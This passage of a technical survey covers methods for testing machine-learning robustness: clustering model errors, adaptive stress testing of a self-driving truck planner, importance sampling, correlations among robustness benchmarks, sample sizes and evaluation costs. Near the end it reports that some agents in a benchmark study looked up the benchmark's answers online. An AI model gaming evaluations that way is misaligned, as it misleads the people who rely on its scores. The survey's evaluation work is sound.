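The ten most typical images in a Domino cluster give too favourable an impression of the whole cluster. CB-SLICE did better on every dataset, but it had two advantages. It clusters only the mistakes, which raises both scores because planted groups make up a larger share of the mistakes than of all images. The researchers had also included the misleading cues, such as the background, in the list of features, whereas a tester who hasn't thought of kneeling people would leave "kneeling" off that list.

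These percentages don't measure how much of a failure region a cluster covers. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that a method can split one true group into several clusters or merge several groups into one cluster, so the share recovered depends on how researchers match clusters to groups. Most papers therefore report only how pure the clusters are.

### Clustering the reasons for an answer

A model can rely on the same misleading cue in two images that look different. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) therefore clusters heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the model's answer. If one cluster of heatmaps for smiling faces highlights a watermark instead of the mouth, the model has probably learned to detect the watermark.

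Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under deliberately hard conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only 10 in each rare group. SpRAy gave consistently accurate results only for the red squares, the simplest images. On four of the nine dataset versions, they could not get usable group labels. For faces with a watermark, only 6 of the 30 images SpRAy put into one rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

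Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been real discoveries. In a test on tissue slides, the researchers had planted slide colour as a cue, but SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures. The bar appeared in only one of the two classes, so a model could have learned to use it as well.

Counterfactual explanations are another way to look for misleading cues. A program changes an image as little as possible until the model gives a different answer, and a person checks what changed. If the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark got darker, it relies on the watermark. Delzer and Bender used such images to retrain their models and got the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine dataset versions. On one version of the tissue slides, however, the average did not improve, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1%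 to 36.2%. The researchers also replaced the human checker with a model trained on unbiased data, which few projects would have.

### False finds

A search through enough groups will find some where the model looks less accurate purely by chance. If the cart's testers record ten yes-or-no attributes for each frame, such as "wet floor" and "person kneeling", they have 20 groups defined by one attribute and 180 defined by two. Even if the model were equally accurate in all 200, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 10 of them on average.

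Worst-group accuracy has the same problem. If a model is 95% accurate in each of 20 separate groups and is tested on 50 frames from each, there is a 54% chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower. The lowest score will tend to look worse as testers define more groups.

*CASPER* (2026) describes Slice Finder, a tool that combines attributes in this way and uses significance tests and pruning to narrow the list of groups. A stricter test reduces false positives, but it doesn't correct the estimated accuracy of the remaining groups. Their low scores are partly due to chance, so their true accuracy is probably higher than estimated.

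A second held-out set deals with both problems. The testers split their labelled frames before they start searching, keeping all frames from one run in the same part. They search the first part freely, write down the groups they find, and only then open the second part. If the search finds 13 groups, 10 by luck and 3 real, testing each one at the 5% level on the second part will confirm an average of 0.5 false groups. If the testers divide the 5% threshold by 13, the chance of confirming any false group is at most about 5%. They should report the accuracy measured on the second part.

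The second part also needs enough frames from each suspected group, and the testers can use it for this purpose only once. If they see the results and then change "person kneeling" to "person kneeling in dark clothes", they need new frames to test the new description. The same rule applies to any description of the cases that OODSelect picks.

### Searching a simulator for likely crashes

Even in a simulator, random runs are a slow way to find rare crashes. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), about 800 million random runs of a simple driving program over three weeks produced about 5,000 failures, or one in 160,000 runs.

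Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a crash. A second program, the adversary, adds disturbances to the simulation, such as errors in the measured position of another vehicle. It learns by trial and error to earn the highest total reward. In the version that Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used, the reward at each step is

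$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision}\\ -\alpha-c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance $a$, $d_{\min}$ is the closest that the vehicles came to each other, and $\alpha$ and $c$ set the size of the penalties.

The logarithm steers the adversary towards likelier crashes, because the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities is the logarithm of their product. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 5%, so their logarithms add up to −9.0. Another crash needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.01% and two with a probability of 90% each, and these logarithms add up to −9.4. The adversary gets a higher reward for the first crash, which is also likelier (about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 12,000).

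The distance term lets the adversary learn from near misses before it has found any crash. With $\alpha=100$ and $c=10$, a run that misses by 2 metres has a final penalty of 120, and one that misses by half a metre has a final penalty of 105.

### A test on a commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried such searches on simple driving programs. Warner and colleagues applied two of them, AST and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The disturbances were errors in the vehicle's measured position. DiFS starts with random disturbances, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator to produce more like them, and repeats.

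| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both searches had 1,000 training runs before the final test, and they found collisions during training too. The paper presents both as more efficient than random testing, but random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the exact speed-up can't be calculated. The true collision rate under random disturbances could be as high as about 0.15%. On that basis, DiFS found collisions at least 20 times as often per run in the final test as random testing would, and AST at least 600 times as often.

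The AST figure is a poor measure of danger on the road because AST's collisions needed extremely unlikely disturbances. The log-probabilities differ by almost 1,400, which makes a typical AST collision astronomically less likely than a typical DiFS one under the assumed noise. AST rewards likely crashes, but it is not guaranteed to find the most likely ones. Warner and colleagues also found that its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure region. Testers can add a reward for crashes that differ from earlier ones, or repeat the search from several starting points.

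A collision also isn't always the planner's fault. In four of the nine collisions DiFS produced, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle, so only five were planner failures.

Warner and colleagues clustered the disturbances in 300 AST collisions to find a general description of the crashes, and identified three patterns. Errors in distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors, and the moments just before impact mattered most. To test these patterns, the researchers replayed a typical disturbance from each and found that it caused collisions in the same scene and in similar ones.

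All of these results depend on the simulator and the assumed noise. The researchers treated the noise as a specification rather than measuring a real sensor, and argued that a truck whose sensor meets that specification should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. But their noise model gives each moment a separate random error. A miscalibrated sensor might misjudge distance in the same direction for several seconds, which is almost impossible under the model. A search for crashes will also find crashes caused by mistakes that make the simulator harsher than reality, so testers should recreate a sample of the crashes with real equipment, using a foam dummy or an empty yard.

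### Finding the boundary between passing and failing

Testers can use a binary search to find how far the danger extends, which a list of crashes doesn't show. Suppose the cart's testers want to know how close a person can step out in front of it before it fails to stop in time. They fix the cart's speed and search between 0 and 6.4 metres, as in the search for the smallest harmful ε. Each run halves the range, so six runs locate the boundary to within 10 centimetres, while testing at every 10 centimetres would take about 64. Repeating the search at five speeds lets them draw the boundary on a graph with 30 runs instead of 320.

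This method works only if there is a single boundary at each speed. A cart might stop for a person at 1 metre and at 4 metres but fail at 2 metres, where a shelf hides the person's legs. It therefore makes sense to test a few points well inside the apparently safe area. If the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions, the testers must repeat each run and draw the boundary at a chosen failure rate.

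Testers can't graph the results with ten variables instead of two, but they can train a classifier on the runs so far to predict which conditions cause failure, then run new tests where the classifier is least certain. *HOLMES* (2026), a paper on testing electronic circuits, uses a related idea to look for the "failure center", the most likely point in the failure region. The paper explains that this point is a good place to concentrate further tests because most failures in use should happen near it.

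### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Searching specifically for failures distorts estimates of how common they are. Random runs give an unbiased estimate but take a lot of time. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Testers would need about 280,000 random runs to see 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10%.

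Importance sampling combines the two approaches. Testers deliberately run dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then reweight the results to match normal use, much as they can reweight old test cases to match a new warehouse. If $p(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in use, $q(x)$ is their probability in the test, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate over $N$ runs is

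$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

Suppose a person steps in front of the cart on a wet floor in 1% of real runs. The testers simulate 1,000 runs and include this event in half of them.

| Conditions | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out, wet floor | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 25 of 500 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 of 500 |

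The estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 2,000. Without the weights, it would be 1 in 40. Random testing would need about 50,000 runs to produce 25 failures, so the method appears to have cut the number of runs by 98%.

That saving depends on other conditions producing almost no failures. A single failure in the second row would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate, making it almost five times as high. Even with no failures in 500 runs, the failure rate there could be as high as 0.6%, more than ten times the whole estimate. The testers therefore need either good reasons to believe the other conditions are safe or many more runs to check them.

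The best $q$ would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in use. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) approximates it with the failures that AST has learned to cause. But as with reweighted test cases, a single failure gets a very large weight if its conditions are common in use and rare in the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the rare mistakes of language models, limits this risk by drawing some test cases from $p$. If a tenth of the cases come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10. Long runs make the problem worse because the weights of their steps multiply. If each of a hundred steps has a weight of 0.9, the run has a weight of about 0.00003.

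Any mistake in $p$ also affects the result. If people step out on wet floors in 2% of real runs instead of 1%, the estimated rate doubles to 1 in 1,000. The testers can correct this by recalculating the weights, without running the simulator again. Correcting the 25 failures is harder if the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one.

### What each test shows about a failure region

The attack on the cart's frames found harmful alterations within ε of 430 frames that the model normally gets right. This shows that failures lie close to those frames, but it does not measure how often anything in the warehouse would cause them. Still, if the model fails on frames with kneeling people after half the alteration that other frames need, it probably has little margin for error there, and the testers should photograph more kneeling people.

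Testing a system on randomly altered inputs estimates how often it fails, at least for the changes the testers chose, but can easily miss rare failures, such as one that occurs with only 1 in 10,000 glare patterns.

Data from a new setting show which failures matter there, but seldom what causes them. In the second warehouse, half of the cart's 72 mistakes were on frames with the new type of forklift. If those forklifts work mainly in a dim corner, the cause could be the light rather than the forklift. The testers can find out by filming the forklift in good light and other vehicles in the corner. If the model gets 8% of the well-lit forklift frames wrong and 40% of the frames of other vehicles in the corner, adding a lamp there would help more than collecting thousands of pictures of the forklift.

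## Whether one test can replace another

A good result on one of these tests usually doesn't predict good results on the others, which matters to a project that can run only one or two. The exceptions are narrow. For example, performance in simulated snow predicts performance in real snow fairly well, but the same is not true of fog.

### The first large comparison

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, such as corruptions and PGD attacks. Others used unaltered images from new sources, including the ImageNetV2 test set.

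More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with that to attacks. The corruption results therefore explain about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and the attack results almost none.

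A few individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted results on the new test sets better than the average of all corruptions did. But models trained on blurred images gained little on those test sets.

Models trained against attacks had high effective robustness on one natural test, which scores a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, their accuracy averaged 6.7 points above what their clean accuracy predicted. But attack training had also lowered their clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy in the new setting minus that of the same model without the special training. It averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 networks, so the ordinary versions would have been the better choice.

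One attack-trained model gained on both measures when tested on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

### Larger models and more data

In 2020, extra training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural tests, and it didn't help much. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Later models have made much larger gains in some new settings, but their results under attack have not improved as much.

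Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image models in *Beyond Accuracy*. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each kind of model kept under attack, under the ImageNet-C corruptions, and on images in new styles such as sketches and silhouettes. Each pair of rows compares matching sets of models.

| Models | Clean accuracy | Kept under attack | Kept under corruption | Kept in new styles |
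|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82% | 12% | 66% | 60% |
| Attack training | 74% | 52% | 62% | 63% |
| Transformers, ImageNet | 81% | 21% | 69% | 61% |
| Transformers, larger ImageNet-21k | 84% | 17% | 75% | 69% |
| Ordinary training | 81% | 18% | 62% | 56% |
| Vision-language models | 74% | 10% | 60% | 100% |

Apart from clean accuracy, only two of these differences are significant at the 5% level: the attack-trained models' gain under attack and the vision-language models' gain in new styles. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the vision-language models an accuracy of about 74% in new styles, compared with 45% for the ordinary models. Part of this gain probably comes from web training data that already contained such styles, though Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models also beat other models trained on similarly large datasets.

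The same multiplication shows that attack-trained models were less accurate than ordinary models in new styles (about 47% compared with 49%), even though they kept a larger share of their accuracy (63% compared with 60%).

Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attacks and either of the other two measures. Some earlier studies, which tested fewer and older models, had found one. There is less evidence for language models, and it is just as mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found no correlation for one model, a negative correlation for a larger version of it, and a positive correlation for a third model.

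*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks succeeded less often against larger models and models trained on more data. The study tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured how often altering an image that a model had classified correctly made the model misclassify it. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with ten times as much data, and by 13.4 with a model ten times as large. On the study's fitted curve for data, the rate falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest. Some of that fall may come from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

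The paper's six kinds of alteration include coloured masks, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and changes of style. Despite the paper's title, none involves a search for the worst change to each image. In the terms used here, the study measures perturbation resilience and out-of-distribution error, so it gives no reason to skip a test such as AutoAttack on a large model. Web training data may also contain the ImageNet-C corruptions, the problem that led Li and colleagues to create LAION-C.

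### What attack training does to other scores

Attack training improves performance on some corruptions and harms it on others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain much of this pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes, such as a gradual shift from light to dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Random noise is relatively strong in the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the low ones.

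Ordinary models use fine detail that people can hardly see. Yin and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet pictures stripped of everything except this detail, and it still got more than 50% right. Attack training makes a model rely less on such detail and more on broad patterns. The model is therefore more accurate on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but less accurate when anything disturbs the broad patterns. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, attack training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. Attack training might help the cart when its sensor is noisy but make it perform worse in the foggy loading bay.

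Frequency only partly explains whether training on one disturbance helps a model handle another. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Developers therefore can't assume that training on a similar disturbance will help with the real one.

On small medical images, attack training helped much more. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of model on five datasets. Ordinary models could use any feature. Attack-trained models relied mainly on robust features, which stay informative after a small attack. The third kind could learn only from nonrobust features, which a small attack can switch from one class to another.

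To train the third kind, the researchers altered each image slightly until an ordinary model gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. A model trained on it still classified 59.24% of the original tissue slides correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The nonrobust features are therefore useful on ordinary images, even though people can't interpret them.

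| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary model | Attack-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Under AutoAttack, the attack-trained models scored between 57% and 74% on the five datasets, and the other two kinds scored almost zero. Attack training also gave the best results on corrupted images in every dataset except the pneumonia one. But these figures are averages over all the corruptions, so losses on contrast like those in Yin and colleagues' study could be present without showing. The researchers used only 32-by-32-pixel images and one type of network, and didn't test images from a new hospital.

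A misleading cue may also stop matching the right answer in a new hospital or warehouse, and training against attacks can make a model rely on such cues more. Suppose a person's outline against a dark shelf changes the pixels by 2/255, while a yellow vest changes them by 50/255. An attacker with an ε of 8/255 can erase the outline but not the vest, so a model trained against that attacker learns to look for the vest. It then does worse in a warehouse with blue vests. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proved a version of this for simple linear models. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the harm arises only when the misleading cue has a larger scale than the true one, but under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks it can arise without that difference. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang,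 2026) found, in theory and on artificial data, that ℓ∞ alterations can instead reduce reliance on a misleading cue that matches the right answer only moderately often.

### Simulated and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. It compares each model's score on artificially altered scenes with its score on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night.

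| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so testers can't choose a substitute by its name.

The results for fog and night don't fully support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion, even for their own task, that researchers can compare models without photographing real conditions. They also correlated raw scores without allowing for better models scoring higher on every test. Their figure of 0.759 is therefore relevant to someone choosing among models of varying quality, while Taori and colleagues' 0.24 is relevant to someone asking whether training specifically against corruptions will help elsewhere. *DispBench* (2025) assumes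 that the street-scene result also holds for other vision tasks, but this needs to be checked for each task.

### From many models to one

A test can correlate strongly with accuracy across many models and still predict a single model's accuracy poorly. Suppose candidate models' accuracies in a new warehouse have a standard deviation of 8 points. If a substitute test has a correlation of $r$ with those accuracies, the typical error of a straight-line prediction is $8\sqrt{1-r^2}$ points. With $r=0.24$, the error is 7.8 points, compared with 8 without the test. It falls to 5.2 points with $r=0.759$ and 4.0 with $r=0.867$. Even at 4.0 points, a prediction of 85% would have a 95% range of about 77% to 93%, which is far too wide for most pass marks. Fitting the line also requires labelled results from the new setting.

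A correlation across models can also hide what happens when developers change one of them. Here are invented results for two network designs:

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 5% | 60% |
| Small, attack training | 40% | 55% |
| Large, ordinary training | 15% | 75% |
| Large, attack training | 55% | 70% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, yet attack training lowers each design's score in the new setting by 5 points. This is how Hesse and colleagues could find no correlation across 326 models while Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, found a trade-off within each design. Across their 55 models, attack training lowered performance on most datasets of unfamiliar images.

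The strength of the attack, ε, also matters. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared adversarial accuracy with scores on 106 other benchmarks, and some of the correlations changed considerably as ε increased. Liu and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than older networks, and attribute the disagreement to different values of ε.

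### Which tests can be skipped

| Result in hand | Test to skip | Evidence | Link | Skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | New setting | Correlation of −0.05 on ImageNetV2; none significant across 326 models in new styles | None found | No |
| New setting | Attack | The same studies | None found | Only if the claim involves no opponent |
| Attack | Corruptions | Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast | Varies by corruption | No |
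| Corruptions | New setting | Correlation of 0.24 after allowing for clean accuracy | Weak | No |
| Artificial snow | Real snow | Correlation of 0.867 in one task | Fairly strong | For a shortlist, but not for final approval |
| Artificial fog or brightness | Real fog or night | Correlations of 0.349 and 0.270 | Weak | No |
| Clean accuracy | New setting | Close to a straight line on many tasks, but not on tissue slides | Strong to none | For ranking models, once labelled data confirm the line |
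| Proof for all changes within ε | Random changes within the same ε | Logic | Certain | Yes |

Only the last row describes a full replacement. If a proof covers every alteration within ε for 60% of frames, random noise within ε can't cause a failure on any of those frames. This replacement saves little work in practice because the changes caused by fog and glare usually exceed ε.

### The case for and against a combined score

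Because the tests give different results, some researchers combine them into one number. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) argues that developers otherwise improve one score without noticing losses elsewhere. The benchmark uses five groups of images: clean images, corrupted images, attacked images, images of objects from classes the model never learned, and unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels. The model rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold, which is set so that it accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. It scores a point for accepting an image it classifies correctly, or for rejecting one that it would misclassify or that comes from the last two groups. The combined score is the average over the five groups.

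These are results for three CIFAR-100 models. The last was the top model in RobustBench's ranking for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | New classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12, trained against attacks | 75.95% | 72.25% | 58.85% | 34.18% | 60.11% | 60.27% |
| ResNet-18, trained for corruptions | 81.99% | 78.02% | 12.41% | 52.05% | 72.63% | 59.42% |
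| WideResNet-70-16, trained against attacks | 80.38% | 72.74% | 63.99% | 42.86% | 5.94% | 53.18% |

The wider test reveals a serious weakness in the RobustBench leader, which confidently assigns a class to about 94% of unrecognisable images. The ResNet-18 has an equally serious weakness, as it fails on most attacked images, but averaging the scores almost hides this and leaves the model within a point of first place.

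Every combined score also depends on its weights. Hesse and colleagues' QUBA score covers nine qualities, including accuracy, model size and the three kinds of robustness. It measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average on each quality, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\text{QUBA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on quality $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation across models, and $w_i$ is the weight. The rankings hardly change when the researchers calculate the means from a random 100 of their models. But by default, resistance to attacks gets only an eighteenth of the total weight, while the number of parameters gets a sixth. A model can therefore offset a large weakness under attack by being small. Users can change the weights, but then two users may get different rankings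 from the same tests.

Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, use a single measure for both attacks and new conditions, so they don't have to choose weights. The measure compares the probabilities a model gives for two versions of the same input, and requires no labels. They designed it to be independent of accuracy, so a cart that always answers "stop" counts as robust. It also requires pairs of matching inputs, which frames from a second warehouse don't provide.

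A combined score is useful for comparing training methods, because it penalises a method that improves one result at the expense of the others. For approving a system, testers should set a minimum for each test that the written claim requires, and use an average only to choose among the models that pass them all. With a minimum of 50% on attacked images, the ResNet-18 would be rejected regardless of its average.

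## Planning the tests on a small budget

A small project should first decide how precise each result has to be, because that determines how many test cases it needs. The number of cases accounts for most of the cost when tests require labels or real machines.

### How many cases a claim needs

The cart's model got 328 of 400 frames right in the second warehouse, or 82%. If the frames are independent, the 95% margin of error is

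$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{400}}\approx 0.038,$$

so the true accuracy there is probably between 78% and 86%. If the operators require 85%, this result doesn't settle the matter. A margin of 3 points would take about 630 frames. Halving the present margin would take 1,600, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of frames.

Testers who compare two models can get more out of the same labels. Suppose a second model gets 340 of the same 400 frames right, 3 points more. If the testers treat the two scores as if they came from different frames, the margin on the difference is 5.1 points, so the second model could easily be the worse one. But on most frames both models are right or both are wrong, and those frames have no bearing on which is better. Say that only the second model is right on 20 frames and only the first is right on 8. The margin is then

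$$\frac{1.96}{400}\sqrt{(20+8)-\frac{(20-8)^2}{400}}\approx 0.026,$$

and the second model is better by somewhere between 0.4 and 5.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which sets out these statistics for language models, advises researchers to publish paired differences whenever they compare models.

The usual margin is useless when failures are rare. After 50 runs without a failure it comes out as zero, as if 50 runs could prove a machine perfect. The RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, instead calculate how many failure-free runs a claim requires. If $R$ is the share of runs that must succeed and $C$ is the confidence level,

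$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)} .$$

To claim a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 runs without a failure. At the same confidence level, the number of runs needed for any low failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate. Showing that a machine fails less than once a year therefore takes about three years of operation without a failure. Even with a failure rate under 1%, a cart that makes 200 runs a day could still fail about twice a day.

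Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that self-driving cars do no worse on injuries would take only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't establish safety for deaths and injuries, so developers also need other methods. One is to simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reweight the results to match how often they do.

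The count also applies to only one version of the system. If the cart's developers retrain its model after 150 clean runs, the count for the new model starts at zero.

### Frames from the same video

Suppose the 400 frames come from 20 video clips, with 20 frames from each. If the model mistakes a hanging coat for a person, it will probably do so all through that clip, so 20 mistakes are really one mistake seen 20 times. With $m$ frames per clip and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for frames in the same clip, the number of independent frames that would give the same precision is

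$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{400}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 400 frames are worth only 38, and the margin grows from 3.8 points to about 12.

Language model tests have the same problem when they include several rewordings of a question or several answers to it. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of 3 points should have been 5 to 7.5 points.

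The best remedy is to take one frame from each of 400 separate trips, which requires no extra labelling. If the testers already have clips, they can draw 20 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the accuracy on that selection. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses the same method but resamples whole questions instead of individual rewordings.

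### What the tests cost

The prices below assume the following figures, which each project should replace with its own. The GPU makes 2,000 passes a second through the cart's small network and costs $3 an hour. People cost $40 an hour. Two people label each frame, and each takes 30 seconds. A cart run takes two people five minutes, including resetting the scene. An adaptive attack takes one expert two weeks.

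| Test | Size | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 75 settings on 1,000 images | 38 seconds | 3 cents |
| Attack | 4,000 queries on each of 1,000 images | 33 minutes | $2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 images | 7 hours | $21 |
| Labels from a new setting | 400 frames | 7 working hours | $270 |
| Cart runs | 300 runs | 50 working hours | $2,000 |
| Adaptive attack | One defence | 80 working hours | $3,200 |

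The cart runs cost more than a thousand times as much as the standard attack. Computing costs are therefore rarely a good reason to skip a test on a small image model. A better reason is that the result is irrelevant to the claim.

Some computations would still take too long. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All used at least two million queries per image. At that rate, testing 1,000 images would take this GPU more than 11 days. The 33-minute attack would take over two days on a model 100 times slower than the cart's. Backward passes usually take longer than forward ones, so a team should allow extra time for any attack that uses gradients.

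### When every run is expensive

A software agent may make dozens of calls to a large language model in a single task, so the computing itself becomes a major expense. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives the cost of one pass through several benchmarks on that leaderboard:

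| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, web research and files | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web, web browsing | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version, software repair | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, repeating published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |

Reliability tests multiply these amounts because they repeat each task. Five runs of every GAIA task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, would cost $700 at the median price and over $14,000 at the highest. Outside this leaderboard, a single pass through a version of SWE-bench with images cost over $1,000 for two of three leading models, and over $2,200 for the most expensive one, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).

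The program around the model affects the price of a test as much as the model does. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. The price also depends on the model's effort setting. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of $3.76 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, where it scored 66 on the company's index, and $2.72 at the next setting down, where it scored 65. Using the lower setting saves 28%, but the result then applies to that setting. More effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made.

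Scientific models can be expensive to test. According to Hugging Face, testing one new model design on The Well, a scientific benchmark, takes about 960 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, so a project with one such GPU would need about 40 days.

Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for a large set of runs when they searched the logs and found that data had leaked into one of their agent programs, so they had to discard its results. Other agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online. A team should therefore run five or ten tasks first and read the complete logs before paying for the rest.

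### Running only some of the tasks

Tasks that all agents solve or all agents fail don't help to rank them. If an agent has a probability $p$ of solving a task, the task gives information about the agent's ability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 50%. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, so a pass that typically costs $163 would cost roughly $50 to $90.

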